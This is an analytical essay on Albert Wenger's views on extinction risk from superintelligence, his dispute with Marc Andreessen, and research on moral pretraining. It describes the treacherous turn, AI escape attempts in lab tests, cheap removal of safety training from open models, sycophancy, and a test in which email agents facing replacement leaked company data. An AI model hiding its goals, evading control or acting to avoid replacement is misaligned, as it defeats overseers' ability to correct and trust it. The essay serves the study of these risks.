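# Albert Wenger on existential risk from superintelligence and the need for alignment work

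## Who Albert Wenger is and how his view differs from other investors'

Albert Wenger is a German-American venture capitalist and writer who has published on the dangers of superintelligent AI since the 2010s. He is a managing partner at Union Square Ventures, a New York firm that invested early in Twitter. He grew up in a German village, earned a doctorate in information technology at MIT, and ran the bookmarking site del.icio.us until Yahoo bought it. In his book *The World After Capital*, he argues that the defining scarcity has shifted from food in the age of foragers to land, then to capital, and now, with digital technology, to human attention. Most of his writing about AI appears on his blog, *Continuations*.

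Wenger calls himself a technology optimist and thinks AI could help turn Earth into something like a garden of Eden, but he also thinks it could kill everyone. Many technology investors share his hopes for AI but dismiss the danger, and in 2023 he began to argue with them in public.

### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. It exceeds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches a human. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, place both on a single continuum of machine intelligence with a theoretical endpoint they call Universal AI. Wenger does not specify exactly where on that continuum superintelligence begins. His argument depends on the premise that humans could not stop such a system once it turned against them.

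An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces the idea that machines might pose such a risk to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control. Wenger distinguishes existential risk from structural risk, his term for harms AI does through society, such as biased algorithms and growing inequality. He ranks existential risk higher because people can only repair an unjust society if they survive.

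Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior agree with what humans want or value. Teaching material from Stanford distinguishes outer alignment, which concerns whether the objective captures what people want, from inner alignment, which concerns whether the system pursues that objective or a proxy for it. Wenger uses "inner alignment" more loosely, for values so deeply embedded in a system that they are hard to remove.

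### What he has said, and when

Wenger's emphasis has moved over roughly a decade, so the dates matter.

- Between 2014 and early 2018 he wrote *Preparing for Superintelligence*, while *The World After Capital* was still a draft. The post mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014, and current warnings from Stephen Hawking, who died in March 2018. Wenger declines to go over the arguments about whether humans could contain a superintelligence. He asks what it would learn about human values by watching how people behave.
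- The conclusion of the finished book repeats much of that post. It adds the word "neohuman" for a machine with artificial general intelligence, and it grants that neohumans might become superintelligent and threaten humanity. For the reasons, Wenger sends readers to Bostrom.
- In spring 2023 came the third part of *Thinking About AI*, his first direct case that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. He wrote it just after an open letter had called for a six-month pause in AI research and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, had called in *Time* for a complete shutdown.
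- On 26 June 2023, a date recorded by Upcarta's *Artificial Intelligence Existential Risk Dilemmas* (2023), he published a *Continuations* post of the same name about how to warn people without losing them. If nothing terrible happens soon, he feared, the public will stop listening. Researchers who care about structural risk may take the warnings for a distraction. And companies such as OpenAI may use them to win rules that hold back competitors.
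- In November 2023 he published *AI Safety Between Scylla and Charybdis and an Unpopular Way Forward*, which attacks both the people who dismiss AI risk and the people who want governments to regulate it away.
- Around the turn of 2025 he began a series of posts, *Philosophy Mondays*, to develop the humanism of his book into a philosophy for the age after the industrial one.
- Two interviews followed in 2025. SPRIND's *Albert Wenger* (2025), a German-language podcast from Germany's federal innovation agency, came out on 24 August. On 23 November the interviewer Johnathan Bi released a conversation with him. In his introduction to it, Bi (2025), in *Transcript of Interview with USV's Albert Wenger*, reports Wenger's view that companies like Twitter, which his own firm funded, have drained attention away from the upheavals now arriving.
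- In autumn 2025 he returned to the blog series after a break, with a *Continuations* post that takes up Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that he felt a renewed urgency about finding values everyone could share. A later *Continuations* post, from the winter of 2025–26, contains his first attempt at a short list of them.
- By May 2026 he had turned back to structural risk in *Modeling The AGI Economy*, where he suggests that two policy choices will decide who gains from AGI: whether markets stay competitive and whether ordinary people keep their purchasing power.
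- His latest statement on extinction, *A Proposal for a Universal Moral Core*, dates from July 2026 at the latest. In it he announces that he and his wife Gigi will award grants through the Eutopia Foundation, partly for technical work on embedding moral principles in AI systems.

Wenger first treated superintelligence as a side question in a book about economics, and it later became his reason for a philosophical project. His tone also darkened. In spring 2023 he saw "good chances" that a superintelligence would be benevolent. In 2026 he wrote that humanity may well face "decimation or even extinction" unless at least some AI systems have a moral core. Neither statement includes a probability, and the later one is conditional, so it is hard to tell whether he now thinks extinction is more likely or only feels more urgency about preventing it.

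### The quarrel with Andreessen

Marc Andreessen co-founded the web browser company Netscape and then Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture firms in Silicon Valley. On 16 October 2023 he published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Jones (2023) describes as 5,200 words in 15 parts, with line breaks like a poem's. The manifesto had a political audience as well as a commercial one. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that Andreessen had the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, and was about to appear at Schumer's AI forum.

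In a passage that 404 Media quotes, Andreessen calls AI "our Philosopher's Stone" and adds that "we are literally making sand think". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his claims that AI can save lives "if we let it" and that medicine is in the stone age compared with what humans and machines could do together. He argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and he calls the deaths that a missing AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He also lists enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. According to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*, the list includes sustainability, social responsibility and risk management.

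Andreessen does give an argument for the murder charge. If AI would cure diseases, then each year of delay has victims, even though nobody can name them, and anyone who proposes delay should have to count them. That much seems right. But Andreessen counts only the lives AI might save, and a writer at Fortune (2023) asked about the lives it might end. Suppose, for illustration, that getting AI a year sooner saves ten million people but raises the chance of human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, the expected deaths equal the lives saved when the added chance is ten million divided by eight billion, or one eighth of a percentage point. Above that, haste kills more people on average than it saves, even without counting future generations. For his conclusion to hold, Andreessen has to show that the added risk is very small.

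Wenger criticizes this gap. He complains that Andreessen treats critics who raise social or safety questions as Luddites and shills, and writes, "Dismissing AI risks doesn't actually make them go away." He then gives evidence of both structural and existential risks. Income and wealth are already extremely unequal, and he says recent AI advances have made them more so. For existential risk, he cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues on how language models can broaden access to pandemic agents. He also cites Jeffrey Ladish and colleagues, who showed how cheaply someone can remove the safety training from an open model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Together, these two results mean that a maker's safeguards give little protection once a capable model is public.

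This works as an answer to Andreessen because it replaces a general mood about technology with specific findings that he would have to rebut. It is weaker as support for what Wenger had written that spring. Esvelt and Ladish studied what people might do with AI. A superintelligence that removes humans in pursuit of its own goals is a different danger, and evidence about misuse is of little help in judging how likely it is. The November post calls both "existential risk" without distinguishing them.

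Wenger also admits that the evidence is awkward for him, because he had long favoured "permissionless innovation", the freedom to build and publish new technology without asking anyone first. He writes that people like him would do well to face the problem. He thinks some suspicion of safety talk is fair, and his June post had already warned that leading AI companies might use existential risk for "pulling up the ladder" behind them. But he disagrees with Andreessen about what follows from this, because he thinks a danger can be real even if companies exploit it.

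The manifesto's complaint about pessimists is partly right. Fortune points to Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, as someone who sees no positive use for generative AI. But Wenger is not that kind of pessimist, and he shares most of Andreessen's goals despite his criticism. By autumn 2025 he had stopped arguing with people who flatly deny that AI poses an existential risk. He mentions their position and says he won't engage with it.

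### Accepting a future without humans

Wenger allows that one way of going full steam ahead is "intellectually consistent". He describes members of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, as embracing AI as a path to a post-human future. Andreessen's manifesto includes the words "We believe in accelerationism", as Genetic Literacy Project reports. Andreessen also names as an inspiration the philosopher Nick Land, whose essay *Meltdown* contains the line "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

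He calls this consistent because it doesn't depend on playing down the facts. An investor who wants maximum speed has to believe either that the danger is negligible or that the loss would be acceptable. New findings about bioweapons or stripped safeguards count against the belief that the danger is negligible. They don't touch someone who regards human extinction as a price worth paying for more capable successors. (Many people who use the e/acc label would reject that description and say they expect humans to flourish. In that case they are back to making a claim about the size of the risk, and Wenger's reply to Andreessen applies to them too.)

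Whatever he thinks of Land, Andreessen can't easily accept everybody's death for the sake of progress. He argues for speed on the grounds that AI would prevent human deaths, and he calls a preventable death murder.

Wenger's disagreement with true accelerationists is about values. He responds that he loves humanity and believes "we should do our utmost to preserve it". In 2023 he didn't elaborate, but he promised to say more in his next book. His answer is honest but gives little support for his position, and his definition of "human" weakens it further. He counts neohumans as a kind of human because he thinks the ability to create and use knowledge is what makes someone human. By that definition, a planet populated only by thinking machines would still have humans on it, so he needs a further reason to object to biological humans disappearing.

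His later posts partly supply it. In the autumn 2025 post, he discusses Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), who regards succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans as inevitable and seems untroubled by it. Wenger replies that even an inevitable succession could go well or badly for humans, so there is still plenty to work for. In 2026 he makes the diversity and autonomy of different forms of consciousness one of his basic principles. A world with whales, he writes, is "immeasurably richer than one without", and he wants future AI systems to see human consciousness in the same way. This gives him a reason that doesn't rest on loyalty to his own species. An accelerationist could still object that a great variety of machine minds would make up for the loss of humans. But that only supports adding machine minds, and the accelerationist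 would need another argument for why humans should have to go.

### Investors who share the worry

Wenger's view differs from Andreessen's, but other investors also take the danger seriously. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, and led an early funding round for the AI company Anthropic. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, launched a fund in 2025 for start-ups working on AI safety. Mike McCormick founded Halcyon, which pairs a nonprofit with a venture fund and helps people start organisations in AI safety and security.

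All three had funded work on the problem before Wenger announced his grants, and Tallinn has been doing so for much longer. Wenger places his concern within a broader theory of society, which the others mostly lack. He connects the danger from AI to scarce attention, how people treat animals and one another, and how much privacy a technologically powerful society can allow. He also thinks advanced AI systems could have rights, and warns against creating "a large class of new humans" and then mistreating them.

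His practical conclusions also differ. The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which Wenger thought made little sense, mainly because he doubts that governments can coordinate and fears the power they would need. Ralston and McCormick are betting that new companies and organisations can make AI safer, but Wenger has been more doubtful about companies. In 2023 he wrote that for-profit incentives don't align easily with safety, and that building a benign superintelligence would take resources on a scale that only governments can easily command. The Eutopia grants bring him closer to the other funders, although he will also pay people to challenge his principles.

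Wenger has a financial interest in how AI is developed and regulated. His firm, Union Square Ventures, makes money by owning shares in young technology companies, some of which build or depend on AI. In 2015, for example, it led a funding round for Clarifai, an image-recognition company. Such a firm gains when start-ups can use powerful models on fair terms, and it loses when only the largest companies can afford to comply with the rules. Several of Wenger's proposals fit that interest, including his demand that AI companies be required to give outsiders access to their models through an API, which lets other software use them. His proposal for a voluntary moratorium on much larger open models fits it less well, since start-ups can build on such models for free. Andreessen's firm has broadly the same interest, but he reached the opposite view of the danger, so financial interest can't fully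 explain either man's position.

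## Why he takes extinction by superintelligence seriously

Wenger made his case in spring 2023, in a single paragraph of a *Continuations* post. He calls it "super compressed" and sends readers to Yudkowsky's blogging and to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book so systematic that he had to push himself to finish it. The argument runs like this:

1. A superintelligence will pursue goals of its own.
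2. In many scenarios, humans will hinder those goals more than they help.
3. Once the superintelligence concludes this, it will set about removing humans.
4. Humans will be unable to stop it, because it will have spread across many computers and built defences before they discover what it is.

Bostrom's conclusion is more guarded than Wenger's. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, summarizes his thesis as the claim that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems make themselves smarter. Wenger predicts what a superintelligence will do, so his premises need more support than Bostrom's.

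### Goals of its own

The claim about goals rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines it as the claim that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be, a final goal being one pursued for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have counting grains of sand as its only final goal.

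That claim is about what is possible, and doesn't show that a superintelligence will have goals or that they will differ from the ones its makers intended. A newsletter's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the book never establishes that a capable AI must develop goals. The reviewer later conceded that this might be starting to happen. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would get the transcript's author punished. About 74% of the grades were positive, compared with 3% when the models were told that a positive grade would bring the punishment. The models seem to have changed their grades to spare the author. If so, they had a goal beyond the task, but it was a kind one, so the result supports Wenger's hope as much as his fear.

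Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a reason to expect AI systems to have goals that nobody chose. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview, he says that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. They write the code for a process that shapes a huge system to fit its training data, but they don't understand what the process has made. When a version of ChatGPT flattered its users too much, OpenAI couldn't find the flattery and switch it off, so it told the model to stop, which by Soares's account largely failed. Developing AI this way makes unplanned goals quite likely, though they may not be dangerous.

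### Why it would remove people

Wenger bases his next two premises on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain intermediate aims would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The aims Bostrom discusses are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Humans are potential threats to such an agent because they might switch it off or alter its goals, and their bodies and planet are raw material. A modest goal wouldn't remove the danger, because a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had really made 32, unless checking carried some penalty. Bostrom allows exceptions, for instance when an agent faces rivals about as powerful as itself.

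Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Anyone predicting extinction would have to show that AI systems will seek power even if doing so permanently disempowers humanity. Thorstad examines the leading arguments for this claim and finds that none establishes it.

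Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a milder verdict. He finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. He adds that it predicts better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Wenger's superintelligence is such an agent, so his claim that humans couldn't stop it also makes it more plausible that it would act against them. Thorstad's objection still applies, though, because even a machine that could take everything would have to consider the loss of human lives acceptable, and that depends on its values. Wenger's argument works only for a superintelligence that gives those lives little weight, and he doesn't say how likely such a superintelligence is.

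Thorstad thinks such indifference is unlikely in systems that have learned from vast amounts of human writing. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can give the right answer and still fail to act on it. Soares points out that chatbots all agree, when asked, that a person with symptoms of psychosis should get some sleep, yet in practice some have encouraged the delusion.

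### Why nobody could stop it

Wenger expects readers to ask why people couldn't just unplug the machine. He answers that it would hide what it was until unplugging no longer worked, perhaps by manipulating people into building its defences while they thought the work had some other purpose.

Bostrom calls the underlying idea the treacherous turn. In the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines researchers who test an AI in a sealed environment, find that it behaves better as it gets smarter, and release it. But the AI cooperated only while it was weak. Once it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that resistance fails, it acts on its real goals. If an AI could behave this way, good test results would be weak evidence that it is safe.

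Critics reply that people will have many chances to intervene before things get that far. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and counts it among three common objections to worrying about extinction. The argument has some force against Wenger because his scenario depends on secrecy. An AI system would have to become good at lying without getting caught while it was still bad at it. Soares himself says that AI systems have tried to escape in laboratory tests and come nowhere near succeeding. Wenger's scenario leaves out warnings of this kind. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that a superintelligence could do far less damage if people chose not to connect it to everything. Both replies assume that developers would heed a warning and give up some convenience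 or profit, and competition makes that doubtful.

### "Non zero likelihood"

Wenger argues that humanity must proceed with caution because the likelihood of extinction is "non zero". He doesn't say that it is bound to happen, but writes that with existential risk "one doesn't need certainty".

He is right about certainty, but a probability merely above zero is not enough to justify a large effort. If the chance that a superintelligence kills all eight billion people is one in a billion, the expected number of deaths is eight. That would justify hardly any precaution, since delaying a useful medicine by a week could easily cause more than eight deaths. If the chance is 1%, the expected number is 80 million, which would justify an enormous effort.

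Counting future generations doesn't justify the step, because it raises the stakes of every extinction risk. If extinction would also prevent a quadrillion future lives, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it means an expected loss of a million lives. That applies equally to the chance that humanity dies in a pandemic that a superintelligence would have prevented. Haste and delay both carry some risk, and to argue for caution, Wenger would still need to know which is larger.

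Wenger gives no probability of extinction. A precise one may be too much to ask because, as Kasirzadeh notes, data on unprecedented risks are scarce and estimates lean on subjective judgement, but he could have given a minimum. A one-in-a-thousand chance means eight million expected deaths. Someone who gives each of his four premises only an 18% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, still ends up at about one in a thousand once a superintelligence exists. To get a much lower figure, a skeptic has to be very confident that at least one premise is false. This argument would have made Wenger's call for caution much stronger.

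Wenger compares superintelligence with asteroid strikes and the climate crisis. Both show that it makes sense to prepare for disasters that may never come, but not that a non-zero chance is sufficient reason to do so, because people know a good deal about the size of both dangers. Astronomers can count craters and track asteroids, and climate scientists can measure the warming so far, but there are no past superintelligences to study. The climate comparison works better as an explanation of why people ignore warnings. Wenger says the more extreme views about the climate were also widely dismissed.

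### How far he follows Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Wenger accepts the mechanism that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe, and their answer to people who propose pulling the plug. But he disagrees with Yudkowsky about the odds. He says he is "not in the camp" that considers extinction guaranteed, and he sees "good chances" that a superintelligence would be benevolent.

This leaves him fairly close to Bostrom, who thinks that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare, but that it is probably easier to build one that values only calculating the decimals of pi. Yudkowsky and Soares are much further from Wenger. Soares says that building superhuman AI anytime soon, with anything like modern methods, would be "a death sentence". They think that even a machine that hated nobody would use the world's resources for its own ends, and people would die as a side effect.

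In the 2023 post, Wenger gives no reason for the hope that a superintelligence will be benevolent. He even calls it absurd to expect a good outcome from the way companies train models, which is why he wants to start with moral training. Perhaps he means that the chances are good only if developers change their methods, but he doesn't say so.

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to a Kantian tradition in which greater rationality brings a better understanding of morality and a better ability to act on it. This view would give some support to Wenger, who derives his humanism from the existence of human knowledge and wants AI systems to embrace that humanism too. Bostrom anticipated this reply, arguing that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them.

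*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario treats intelligence and values as wholly independent, which classical decision theory simply assumes. This is a fair reason to think a superintelligence with bizarre goals is less likely, but values that develop together with intelligence aren't necessarily kind to other species. Wenger's example is industrial meat production, which he regards as humanity's biggest failing in its treatment of animals.

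Soares also argues that the friendliness of current chatbots is no evidence either way about whether they care about helping people. A model that does care and a model that cares about something which merely overlapped with helping during training would look alike today. He compares this to early humans' taste for sugar and fat, which led them to eat healthily in their surroundings but made people unhealthy once they could manufacture Oreos and Doritos. He therefore looks at the odd failures instead, such as the chatbots that encouraged psychosis.

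If Soares is right, Wenger can't base his hope on how helpful AI has been so far. But evidence that fits both stories doesn't establish the grim one either. Soares supports that one with theory, some worrying failures and an analogy with evolution. According to a review in Lawfare, the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, roughly the first two thirds of the book tell a story that people in Yudkowsky's circle worked out mostly between 2005 and 2008, long before modern chatbots. So Wenger seems right to reject certainty, though his "good chances" are still a guess.

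### Three dilemmas about speaking up

Wenger's June 2023 post on *Continuations* treats the side effects of warning people as three dilemmas.

Wenger thinks climate campaigners have faced the problem of the boy who cried wolf since the 1980s. Because the oceans absorbed most of the extra heat, little seemed to be happening, and later warnings became easier to disregard.

Another is that the warnings may look like a distraction from structural risk, which Wenger regrets because it turns some AI experts who should be his allies into opponents. Swoboda and colleagues tested the complaint and found it weak. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. More investment could also pay for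 work on present harms. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on existential risk.)

Leading companies may also use the warnings against their competitors. Wenger recalls that Facebook didn't object to much privacy regulation because it knew that smaller companies would find compliance harder. Motives are hard to judge in such cases. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause in AI development while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. A pause might preserve Anthropic's lead over weaker rivals, but it would also halt the progress that its future shareholders would be paying for.

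Wenger speaks up anyway because he thinks the subject is far too important to stay silent about. He wants to be measured and steady, "more like a marathon runner than a sprinter". He also wants to acknowledge other risks before critics raise them and to watch for anti-competitive moves.

Wenger thinks Yudkowsky's demands make little sense, but he is glad that Yudkowsky is uncompromising, because this stretches the Overton window, the range of opinions the public regards as acceptable, until concern about existential risk looks sensible. This approval is hard to reconcile with Wenger's fear of crying wolf. The more extreme the best-known warning is, the more credibility measured warnings could lose if nothing happens. Yudkowsky predicts disaster only if someone builds a superintelligence, so quiet years before then would not prove him wrong, but a public that has lost patience may forget that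 condition.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Wenger calls existential risk the "high order bit", the term for the digit that counts most in a binary number. Putting survival first is hard to dispute if existential and structural risk are separate, but Kasirzadeh argues that they are not.

She distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster, as in Wenger's argument. On the accumulative route, which doesn't require a superintelligence, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. In her example, set in 2035, fabricated videos have destroyed trust in the news, governments watch their citizens constantly, criminals break into household devices, and automated trading has made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets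 crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another slide into war, although each of these problems might have been manageable alone.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which quickly grew from a regional crisis into a global one. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but not that a collapse would be permanent, and most of the world recovered from it. She says the accumulative route needs further support, for instance from computer simulations, though she sees no inherent reason to think it less likely than the decisive one. Both currently rest largely on imagined scenarios.

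Even so, her account weakens Wenger's ranking. If mass surveillance or the loss of trust can contribute to a permanent collapse, some structural risks are also existential, and the argument from survival gives people a reason to work on them now. Wenger could keep his principle by ranking dangers by how badly they might end, whatever their cause. He later moved some way in this direction when he worried, in one of his *Philosophy Mondays* posts, that AI systems may exceed human powers just when institutions are weaker than they have been in a long time. On that view, repairing institutions is part of preparing for a superintelligence.

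### How soon

In 2023 Wenger wrote that people need to accept that superintelligence will arrive faster than they had thought. He goes further in the later post, calling it "quite possible" that AI systems will soon begin to improve themselves and set off an intelligence explosion.

The first expectation has held up well. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark, the length of the tasks that AI models can reliably complete had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In March 2024 Anthropic's best model could handle software tasks that take a person about four minutes. That rose to an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours the year after that. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates the growth behind such gains. Each year a dollar buys about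 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same computing power. Together these multiply to roughly a tenfold increase a year. The paper lists results that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the conversion of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

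Evidence for self-improvement is more mixed. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. In one experiment, Claude-powered agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, for about $18,000 in computing costs. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue, and that full self-improvement hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable.

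In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark still puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. That wouldn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues explain that self-improvement could make the growth rate keep rising, but that real-world growth usually hits limits and levels off, and nobody knows where those limits lie for AI research.

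Rapid progress makes Wenger's warning more urgent without making a superintelligence more likely to be hostile. It matters most for his claim that humans would notice too late, because the faster AI systems improve, the less time developers will have between the first failed attempt by a model to deceive them and the first successful one.

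## His proposal to build a benevolent superintelligence

Wenger's first remedy, in his spring 2023 Continuations post on existential risk, was well-funded efforts to create "a benign superintelligence". He thought that some of the richest people and companies, as well as governments, might be able to help pay for this. He wrote that the key would be to invert the way developers had trained models so far.

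Wenger has misgivings about building powerful machines at all. In *Machina Deus*, he warns that "Gods, once called, may be impossible to get rid of." His proposal to build a benevolent superintelligence is consistent with this warning if somebody is going to build a superintelligence anyway, which he told readers to accept in 2023.

### Pretraining and RLHF

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. Developers gather a huge body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then checks which token came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token a little more likely. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a probability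 of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives a penalty of 4.6. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue a sermon as readily as a scam email, because pretraining doesn't reward it for preferring the sermon.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then pushes the model towards answers that people like:

1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
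2. The model produces several answers to each new prompt, and people choose the better ones.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers. In the usual version, two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win a person's vote, and a lead of two points means an 88% chance of winning it.
4. The developers adjust the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with.

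Wenger compares this to letting a child grow up without moral guidance and expecting occasional scolding to produce a well-behaved adult. In a later post, he replaces the scolding with a ten-minute conversation about morals just before adulthood.

Some research supports him. The reward model usually also starts as a pretrained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* shows that it keeps some of that model's leanings between agency (roughly, achievement and independence) and communion (warmth and getting on with others). These leanings persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of human feedback. In Wenger's terms, the parent who scolds the child was raised on the same reading. What the parent asks for is also a problem. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, questions the common assumption that a machine aligned with people's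 preferences is also aligned with their values. Someone who values honesty may still prefer the more flattering of two answers.

But the comparison understates how much moral guidance a model gets. The web contains philosophy, court rulings and plenty of advice about how to treat other people. A pretrained model is trained on far more moral reasoning than any child encounters, but that reasoning is mixed in with everything else, and pretraining doesn't teach the model to give it priority.

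### A corpus of moral reasoning

Wenger proposed instead to write a large corpus of moral reasoning and train a model on it before training the model on "all the world's output", so that the moral reasoning would form the system's core. He suggested using existing models to speed up the writing.

The writing has proved quite feasible. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), researchers used a small open model to rewrite harmful web text so that it explained the risks, producing more than 100 billion tokens. The idea of shaping values during pretraining slightly predates Wenger's post. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* dates the first academic paper on it to 26 months before *Safety Pretraining*, which means February 2023.

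The order of training is a bigger difficulty. A model trained first on moral reasoning is then trained on far more text of other kinds, which adjusts the same parameters. This could weaken the early moral lessons, much as Wenger says that lessons added late are not deeply learned.

### What happened when researchers tried it

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens each. One version was trained on ordinary text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly. These documents were written as news articles, research papers, film plots and other formats,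 and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. Some scenarios matched the synthetic documents, and others came from a textbook that the researchers had kept out of those documents.

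| What the model read | Bad choices, matching scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing discussion of AI, which fits Wenger's plan to write something new. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the 45% is less alarming than it looks. The fall to 9% is more striking, and it carried over to the textbook scenarios.

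The benefit also persisted after later training. After the same fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. But Tice and colleagues didn't use the long reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that leading companies now rely on. The good examples also didn't have to come first. When the researchers added them only in the final 1% of pretraining, the fine-tuned model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they spread them throughout. This result doesn't support Wenger's claim that moral reasoning must come before the web.

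OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a harder test. The company trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, between pretraining and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the good examples still helped, but less. In realistic conversations, models trained on good examples and models trained on bad ones behaved about equally well, and on one benchmark the bad examples led to better behaviour. When the models worked as agents, neither set made a significant difference on average.

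This is the strongest evidence against expecting much from a moral corpus, because a superintelligence would be an agent and would have had a lot of later training. It isn't decisive, because OpenAI tried only one kind of document and suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that adding them earlier might work better.

Training on a different kind of document did affect agents. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts that discussed how the models should behave and why, as set out in a specification, and then fine-tuned them on example conversations. They tested each model as a company's email agent that discovered it might be replaced and could prevent this through harmful acts such as leaking company data. The share of harmful choices fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Without the extra texts, fine-tuning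 on conversations that included written-out reasoning reduced the shares only to 48% and 14%. With enough of these conversations, though, the second model did about as well without the texts.

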